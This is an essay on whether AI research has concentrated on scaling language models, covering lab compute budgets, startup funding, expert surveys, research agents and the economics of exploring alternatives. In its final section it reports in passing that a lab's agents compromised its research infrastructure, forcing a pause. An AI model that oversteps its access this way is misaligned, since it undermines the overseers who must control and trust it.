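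Two newer studies of the whole of computer science do find that research has narrowed. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly researchers used the most distinctive words in the abstracts of 7.2 million papers. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every word is equally common and approaches 1 if a few words account for nearly all the use. The coefficient had been steady since 1990 but rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 to more than 55 percent in the same period.

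Lu and colleagues also found that 54 percent of the 918,862 moves researchers made between subfields were into AI. Because up to 46 percent could have been out of AI, the figures imply a net gain for AI of at least 70,000 moves, which is substantial but much smaller than the 54 percent figure alone suggests.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became more alike at an almost constant rate, slowing slightly after 2021. Physics and mathematics papers did not become more alike. The researchers attribute the trend in computer science to the field's growing concentration on deep learning and generative AI. More uniform writing could also be part of the cause. Computer scientists increasingly use the same section headings, and standard formats explained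 much of a similar trend in biomedicine.

The studies disagree about timing. Lu and colleagues see a break in 2017, while Bekkerman and colleagues see a steady trend that had begun by 2015. Both results are compatible with those of Klinger and colleagues if computer scientists moved into AI while AI itself stayed about as varied as before. For someone choosing among AI methods, variety within AI matters more than variety across computer science. Lu and colleagues' data on this are fairly encouraging, since AI produced more new terms than the rest of computer science and abandoned fewer.

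### How laboratories use their research compute

Published papers show what researchers work on, but not how computing power is allocated. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. These estimates don't fit the common picture of a scaling laboratory that spends nearly everything on a single enormous training run.

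The estimate is based on figures that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and on some guesswork. For GPT-4.5, the largest model, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI spread part of its research costs over two years. Spreading them over three would lower the final runs' share only from 10 percent to about 8.

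Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their spending on research computing to sell shares. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
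| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where a video model whose training cost is poorly known makes up about 40 percent of the training total. They also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than the final runs.

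Companies behind the frontier might experiment less, since they can copy what the leaders have found to work. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's split looks much like OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to tell whether the pattern holds.

More recent reports give totals without the split. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025, and says Anthropic spent a reported $4.1 billion on training that year, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports nearly as much as that total for the first half of 2026 alone, though its figure presumably includes the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI expects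 to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028.

A large part of a scaling budget therefore already goes to searching for better methods. Most of that search probably stays close to the current approach, such as the routine tests of data mixtures, learning rates and model shapes that a laboratory has to do before a large run. Some of the money spent outside the final runs goes to producing training data or to full-sized models that disappoint, neither of which is exploration. Demis Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that the company puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, but he didn't say how far that innovation departs from language models.

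No laboratory publishes what it spends on distant directions. Even 1 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute outside final runs would have been about $45 million, enough for more than 20 tests at $2 million each, the price assumed earlier for a convincing test of energy-based language models. Without published figures, sceptics who say the big laboratories ignore alternatives are guessing, as are defenders who say the laboratories have quietly tried them.

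### Money for research-first startups

Investors have recently put large sums into startups that promise research before products. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised more than $1 billion. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 research-first laboratories with $94.3 billion in funding.

That total is a poor measure of how much money goes to alternatives, because a new, research-minded company doesn't necessarily use a different method. AMI Labs, which builds world models that predict abstract states, and Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to avoid human data, both depart clearly from the current approach. Their combined funding equals a little over 2 percent of Leonis Capital's total. World Labs is a borderline case, since its world model is a transformer but its data and purpose differ from a language model's. Sara Hooker's Adaption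 Labs builds on pretrained models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, released as its first product a service for fine-tuning existing language models. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has published too little about its methods for anyone to classify it. Someone would have to check all 119 companies to find out how much of the $94.3 billion supports real alternatives.

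These sums are small compared with what companies spend on data centres. Early in 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it for AI. That is about seven times what the 119 startups have raised in total, and about 300 times what AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have raised together. Spending by the large cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute over the coming years, according to its filing for a share sale (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

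But this comparison exaggerates how much goes to scaling research. The cloud companies rent out much of their capacity, and many of the chips are used to answer users' questions or recommend videos. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even at OpenAI, research accounted for only $19 billion of the $34 billion spent in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, and that $19 billion covers more than compute.

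Funding is better compared with the cost of a fair test. At the price per FLOP of Magic's half-million-dollar run, a startup with $1 billion could spend a tenth of it on a single run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. There is therefore now enough money for a large test of world models or learning without human data, although robots, video and simulators add costs that Magic didn't have. If neither direction has produced much after a few years, lack of funding will be a weak explanation.

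The other alternatives have much less money. The largest published language experiments with energy-based transformers used at most 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $2,500 at Magic's price. The learned optimizer Celo2 came from a small academic group. Investors seem to back founders with famous records more readily than research directions, which is understandable when nobody can yet judge the directions. LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Silver led the team behind AlphaGo. An unknown researcher with an equally good idea would have trouble raising a thousandth as much. So the case for public or charitable money is strongest for directions without a famous advocate, and the first grants could be small.

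### Has success narrowed the field?

Several researchers argue that the success of language models has harmed AI research. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, said in 2024 that OpenAI had delayed AGI by perhaps five to ten years. His reasons were that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best work and that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". His estimate is a guess, since measuring the delay would require knowing what researchers would have found otherwise.

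In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, write that "homogeneity kills research". They argue that shared tools and benchmarks give the leading method momentum, so researchers settle for a local optimum, a method that no small change can improve even though a quite different one might be better. The paper does not measure this harm, and it bases its view that language models are such an optimum partly on LeCun's disputed argument that the models' errors compound.

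The Japanese company Sakana AI (2026) makes a similar case in announcing a group for speculative research. Llion Jones, its technology chief and one of the transformer's inventors, argues that current methods work so well that they have stifled the freedom that made the transformer possible. Researchers can always make progress by adjusting today's architecture, optimizer and training objective, so few have a reason to look elsewhere. Sakana AI admits that switching to another method may well give worse results at first, so it wants to free researchers from pressure to raise benchmark scores.

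One of its examples is predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation, which real neurons don't appear to use. Each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and adjusts itself using only local errors. Earlier versions worked poorly in very deep networks, but Sakana AI says its new version can train networks with up to 1,000 layers. If every layer could learn locally, training might be easier to spread across many processors. But successfully training a deep network doesn't show that the method would match backpropagation with the same amount of compute.

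Defenders of the current approach can reply that researchers moved to it because it worked. On this view, the narrowing of research is evidence that the field has learned which methods work, just as a funder using sequential halving, which drops the weaker half of the options each round, should have fewer options in later rounds. For example, machine translation researchers stopped improving phrase tables because neural networks translated better.

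Researchers also still move quickly when something new works. Diffusion models for images had a different training objective from the methods then popular. Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers about them at the five conferences before 2021, but 2,101 in 2025. A field closed to new methods would not have changed so fast. However, the idea dates from 2015, and many researchers took it up only after a few people had made it work well. The example is therefore convincing evidence of openness to ideas that already have a striking result, but much weaker evidence of openness to ideas that need years of work to produce one.

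Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge, using only the pattern of earlier publications. Of the topics their method flagged, 27 percent did surge, twice the rate for topics in general. It now flags world models, among other topics, for 2026 to 2028. A funder could use these predictions to find directions that are about to attract plenty of researchers anyway, but they would be little help in finding the ones that will stay neglected.

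Lu and colleagues accept that a field can make good use of its leading method by concentrating on it, but worry about what remains when researchers need the next one. New methods usually combine existing ideas, so a field that drops too many of them may run short. In their data, the number of ideas in active use rose and then fell after both AlexNet and the transformer, with a steeper fall after the transformer. Their measure is crude because it counts each noun that recurs in abstracts as an idea, and a word can disappear when researchers rename the concept. Old papers also remain available to anyone, or any AI system, trying to revive the ideas in them. The field may instead lose the people who know how to make an old method work, a group that CIFAR's small grants preserved for neural networks.

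### What researchers expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics and just over half from North America. Seventy-six percent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

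The survey question was too narrow to show that experts want a new paradigm, though people often cite the result as proof. Someone who expects language models to reach AGI with one more good idea could have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks AGI is impossible. The survey did not cover which alternative would do better or how much money should go to it. Respondents also chose to take part, and academics, who can rarely afford large training runs, may be more inclined than company researchers to doubt that such runs are enough. The survey also took place before most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning.

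In an older survey, Julian Michael and colleagues questioned specialists in natural language processing (NLP) in the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The main results come from 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Only 17 percent agreed that existing techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

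The respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues believed in scaling, and the average guess was 47 percent, almost three times the actual share. Most respondents (72 percent) said the field focused too much on scale. Apparently, a field can concentrate on a method that most of its members think gets too much attention, as one would expect if researchers are rewarded for making the popular choice. Researchers who overestimate how many colleagues believe in scaling may also be more reluctant to work on something else.

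The view of the 17 percent looks more plausible now than it did in 2022, since language models do most of the tasks that NLP researchers then studied separately. But the statement was about "established existing techniques", and today's models also depend on methods developed after the survey, such as reinforcement learning for long chains of reasoning. Whether the minority was right depends on whether these methods count as new, and the AAAI question has the same problem of definition.

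Statements by well-known individuals are more specific but come from people with a stake in the answer. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more compute would transform everything, and complained that there were more companies than ideas. He has direct experience of both kinds of progress, as an author of the AlexNet paper and a leader of OpenAI's early scaling. He also runs a company that has far less compute than OpenAI and will do better if ideas matter more than scale.

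Hassabis put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 percent. He has less reason to favour either answer, because Google DeepMind can afford to pursue both. His view is also closer to Sutskever's than it may seem, since both expect research and large computers to matter and neither says that the missing ideas must come from outside the current approach. Researchers at a language-model laboratory could find them while working on problems such as memory or how a model learns after its release.

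### The forecast record

Experts' doubts about scaling deserve less weight if the same experts have been too pessimistic about AI progress. "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", by the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

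Some of the forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. Models had reached 94 percent by September.

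This counts against the claim that the current approach was about to stall. A funder who stopped paying for language models in early 2025 because most academics doubted them would have missed rapid progress. It also makes the 76 percent figure in the AAAI survey less persuasive, although AGI is a much longer-term question than a benchmark score.

The record is much weaker evidence about which method is best. The forecasts covered AI's capabilities and revenue, and money, data, chips and new techniques all contributed to the results. Gains from a new idea that laboratories adopted look the same in such a record as gains from a bigger training run. The record also lacks a comparison group, since nobody spent a similar amount on world models or evolution over the same 18 months. Current methods could therefore beat every forecast and still progress more slowly than an alternative would have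 with similar funding. Fast progress can also be very wasteful, because a method that needs a tenth of the compute would be just as valuable whether or not forecasters had expected the current one to do well.

Rapid progress should still change the odds somewhat. Suppose a funder starts from Hassabis's 50 percent chance that an important idea is missing, and thinks the pace of the last 18 months was twice as likely if none is. That lowers the chance to one in three. Each of the 25 possible directions in the worked budget then has about a 1.3 percent chance of success instead of 2 percent, and with a tenfold gain, p·ln k falls from 0.046 to 0.031. At either value, a first test that takes 1 percent of the budget is clearly worth running and one that takes 5 percent isn't, so the forecast record wouldn't change either decision.

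## Whether AI researchers make broad exploration cheaper

Because progress is fast, defenders of scaling can accept most of the case for breadth and still argue for scaling first. Even if a much better learning method exists, far from language models, the quickest way to find it may be to build good AI researchers with the current approach and have them search the alternatives. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the start of such a process. AI systems already do a growing share of the company's development work, and Anthropic expects this trend, "given enough compute", to lead to a system that can design its own successor, though it does not call this inevitable.

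In the worked budget, ten tests at a cost of 5 each left the funder at 0.76 times the baseline, while 46 tests at a cost of 1 each left the funder at 2.18 times the baseline. If AI researchers could cut the cost of a test that much, even someone who is sure that an alternative will win could sensibly scale current methods first.

AI researchers can make broad exploration cheaper only if they can do original research, have enough compute for their experiments, and explore methods very different from familiar ones.

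### What research agents can do

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended on the type of work. It was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

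EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Some of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to delegate.

These are also tasks that a person has already defined. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that the company had built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined work under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. To search neglected directions without much supervision, an AI system would need to choose its own questions, and the report found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

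OpenAI's researchers still criticise the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those insights were probably refinements, since both models belong to the same line of language models as far as outsiders know. Still, contributing ideas to a frontier training run is more than an intern's work, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

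### Learning methods that AI systems designed

In 2024, Chris Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write new loss functions for training language models on human preferences, giving it the score of each attempt before it wrote the next. After about 100 attempts, the best result was a blend of two known losses, which worked well for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model.

A year later, Yixiu Liu and colleagues built ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that proposed, programmed and tested new forms of attention. The agents ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 GPU-hours per experiment. Liu and colleagues judged 106 designs better than comparable human ones. Most of the search used models with about 20 million parameters, and the largest model used to check the designs had 340 million.

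Gains at that size often disappear in larger models. Only two of the 19 modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested at 1.2 billion parameters clearly beat the ordinary transformer. Training all 106 of ASI-Arch's designs once at 1.2 billion parameters would take roughly 11,000 hours on H100 chips, more than half the GPU time of the whole search, and the models would still be far below frontier scale. The agents made ideas easy to generate, but finding out which of them matter would still require expensive training runs.

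### Whether labour or compute is the limit

AI researchers add labour, and how much that speeds up research depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips, but if it is high, they can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing smaller and better experiments.

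In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got about 2.6 when they measured research compute in the ordinary way, and about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of the leading models. Four companies are too few to settle which estimate is right. The estimates differ because they depend on whether small tests are good enough to judge a new method.

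A standard formula shows how much depends on σ:

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is research output, C is compute and L is labour, each relative to today's level, and a is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = C^a·L^(1−a). OpenAI's survey of 101 staff gives an estimate of a. The median respondent would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to keep frontier agents. If those two losses would reduce research output equally, 0.7^a = 0.6^(1−a), so a is about 0.59. This estimate is rough because the answers were hypothetical.

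| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 2.6 | 3.8 | 27 |

The best evidence that extra labour helps comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had warned that an apparent speed-up might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that laboratories could not sustain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain their result. They tentatively credit AI assistance with about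 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made improvement about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most here. The work METR measured was also mostly aimed at improving the current approach, where small tests are most reliable.

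OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. Events in August suggest that the company has plenty of uses for its chips. Security restrictions cut the compute used by one set of reinforcement learning experiments on Astra models by 59 percent, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. Better agents will also find more good ways to use compute to refine language models, so a test of a method far from current ones will have to compete with more projects for the same chips.

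AI labour also costs money. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

Even free labour would improve results little when compute makes up most of a test's cost. Suppose a test costs 5 units, of which 4 are compute. With free labour it costs 4, and the best plan in the worked budget is to run two tests, for a result of 1.01 times the baseline. If only 1 of the 5 units is compute, free labour gives the full improvement, to 2.18 times the baseline. AI researchers would therefore help some directions more than others. A learned optimizer like Celo2 needs little compute and a lot of skilled work, so agents could make it much cheaper to develop. They would help less with robot world models, which also need robots and recordings.

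A large supply of free ideas is worth even less, because each idea still costs 5 units to test. An agent that produces a thousand proposals leaves the funder no better off unless it can also pick out the ones worth testing. If its choices doubled the chance of success per test from 2 to 4 percent, six tests at 5 units each would give 1.15 times the baseline. OpenAI's researchers find that their agents lack this kind of judgement.

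### How far AI researchers would look

Agents trained on the existing literature may mostly propose ideas similar to those already common in it. ASI-Arch's designs were all variants of linear attention, which needs less compute than standard attention, and the language model in Goldie and colleagues' experiments wrote learning rules close to the ones it started from. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic and found only about 200 that were not near-duplicates. Current models are much stronger, but a model that produces more text doesn't necessarily produce a wider range of ideas.

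*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI system generates candidate discoveries, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the system then trains on those accepted. If training never adds new kinds of candidate, the system can find only what it had some chance of generating at the start.

Success can narrow the search further. Suppose that in every round training favours an accepted idea i over an undiscovered idea k. After t rounds, the ratio of their probabilities satisfies

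Q(k)/Q(i) ≤ (starting ratio) × e^(−ηΔt)

Here Δ is the difference in their scores and η is the strength of the training. If ηΔ is 0.1, fifty rounds make the undiscovered idea about 150 times less likely relative to the accepted one. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the system may never find it, however long it runs. Pulling the system back towards its original, broader distribution in each round limits this loss. The system can then still find rare ideas, but this doesn't add any that were missing.

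Even with that safeguard, later discoveries take more attempts. If the chance that an attempt generates the j-th easiest discovery falls as j^(−α), with α above 1, then the number of attempts needed to find D discoveries is proportional to D^α. When α is 2, finding twice as many discoveries takes four times as many attempts.

The theorems are less discouraging than they look because a language model gives almost any text some small probability. The barrier is therefore mostly cost, as Avestimehr and colleagues recognise. Random changes, combinations of old ideas and human suggestions can all widen the range of ideas that models explore. Human fields may fall into the same loop, since they train students on the papers that succeeded. A laboratory could at least tell its agents to spend a fixed share of their time on unpopular methods, which is harder to do with people who have careers to protect.

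Evidence from working scientists is mixed. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 percent of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4 percent in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had already explored more before language models became common, and the gap widened afterwards. Papers in the major fields also spread more evenly over topics.

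Zheng and colleagues' study can't show that AI caused the change, and a field that is new to a scientist may already be crowded. A biologist who starts using transformers, for example, is working in a new field but not adding to the variety of machine learning. Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Nature* in 2026, based on 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but as a group they covered a 4.6 percent smaller range of topics. Many of those papers date from before ChatGPT and used AI to analyse data, which draws people to questions with plenty of data. Zheng and colleagues studied a more recent period, but neither study covers agents that choose their own projects.

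### Original ideas in mathematics

The best evidence against the charge that AI systems only rearrange what they have read comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. By July of that year, people using the AI model Fable had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when systems of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), Terence Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample.

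This suggests that AI systems can now find ideas that experts had missed for decades, which makes it much harder to argue that they could never invent a new learning method. It is less clear whether they could recognise a good one, because checking an idea works so differently in the two fields.

Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify. A computer can calculate one determinant from the formulas and confirm that it is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output. Longer proofs take more work, but a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal version. Informal proofs can still be wrong. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its math manuscripts a day after their release because of a sign error. But once a formal proof passes, it stays correct, and nobody has to repeat it at a larger scale.

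A learning method has no such certificate. Researchers must train models with it, tune a competing method equally well, account for chance, and guess whether the advantage will last in a run thousands of times larger. Suppose 2 of 100 proposed methods are real improvements, and a small test passes both but also passes 5 percent of the others. About seven methods pass, and five of them are false positives. An AI system that trains on its own passing proposals would then learn mostly from false positives. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap, and it gets worse as the easy discoveries run out. If only 2 in 1,000 proposals were real improvements, the same test would pass both and about 50 false positives.

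Some AI research is nearly as easy to check as mathematics. Researchers can test a faster program for a calculation by comparing its output and running time with the original's, and AlphaEvolve's savings in Gemini's training came from work of this kind. Agents will probably advance fastest on such work, which mainly helps the current approach. Mathematical skill could also help a wider search by replacing some experiments with theorems. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, weakened one hope for evolutionary methods by proving, without an expensive training run, that evolution strategies approach gradient descent in large networks. An AI mathematician could examine many neglected methods this way, though theorems about learning often rest on assumptions that real networks don't meet.

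### When it pays to wait

The plan to scale first goes wrong if current methods stall before they produce the AI researchers it depends on. The field would then have lost years it could have spent exploring, and perhaps also the people who knew how to make the alternatives work. Sakana AI accepts that relying on AI to improve itself is a natural plan, but argues that the next breakthrough may come from elsewhere and that people should look for it now.

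A simple rule compares the two risks. Suppose a funder will eventually test a direction in either case, and could use a successful method in every later year. Let B be one year's budget and c the cost of the test today. AI researchers arrive after T years with probability q and divide the cost by m. Waiting is better if

q·(1 − 1/m)·c/B > p·ln k·T

The left side is the expected saving on the test. The right side is the expected value of having the method T years sooner. With p and k from the worked budget, p·ln k is 0.046.

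With OpenAI's target of March 2028, T is about 1.3. If q is one half and m is 5, waiting is better only for tests that cost more than about 15 percent of a year's budget. A laboratory that spends $100 million a year should therefore run the suggested $2 million test of energy-based language models now, since its cost is far below that limit, but should delay a $20 million test. If most of the cost is compute and AI researchers reduce the total by only a fifth, the limit rises to 60 percent, and almost no test is worth delaying.

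The case for waiting is stronger when the delay is shorter. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. With a T of 0.5, a q of 0.9 and a tenfold cut in costs, the limit falls to about 3 percent, and somebody who believes those numbers should postpone all but small tests. Fully automated research would also change the purpose of the search. AI systems able to invent new learning methods on their own would be close to AGI themselves, so a better method could make AGI cheaper but would hardly bring it sooner.

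The delay could also be longer than the technology requires, because a laboratory might have capable AI researchers and still be unable to let them work freely for safety reasons. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, and it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

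Some preparation can't wait for better AI researchers, because new chips take years to develop and robots collect experience in real time. Other work is cheap enough to start with today's agents. They are already fairly good at watching training runs, so a small team could use them to run the matched comparisons that energy-based models still lack. The results would be useful even if much better AI researchers arrived soon afterwards, because those researchers would also need to know which small tests predict what happens in large runs.
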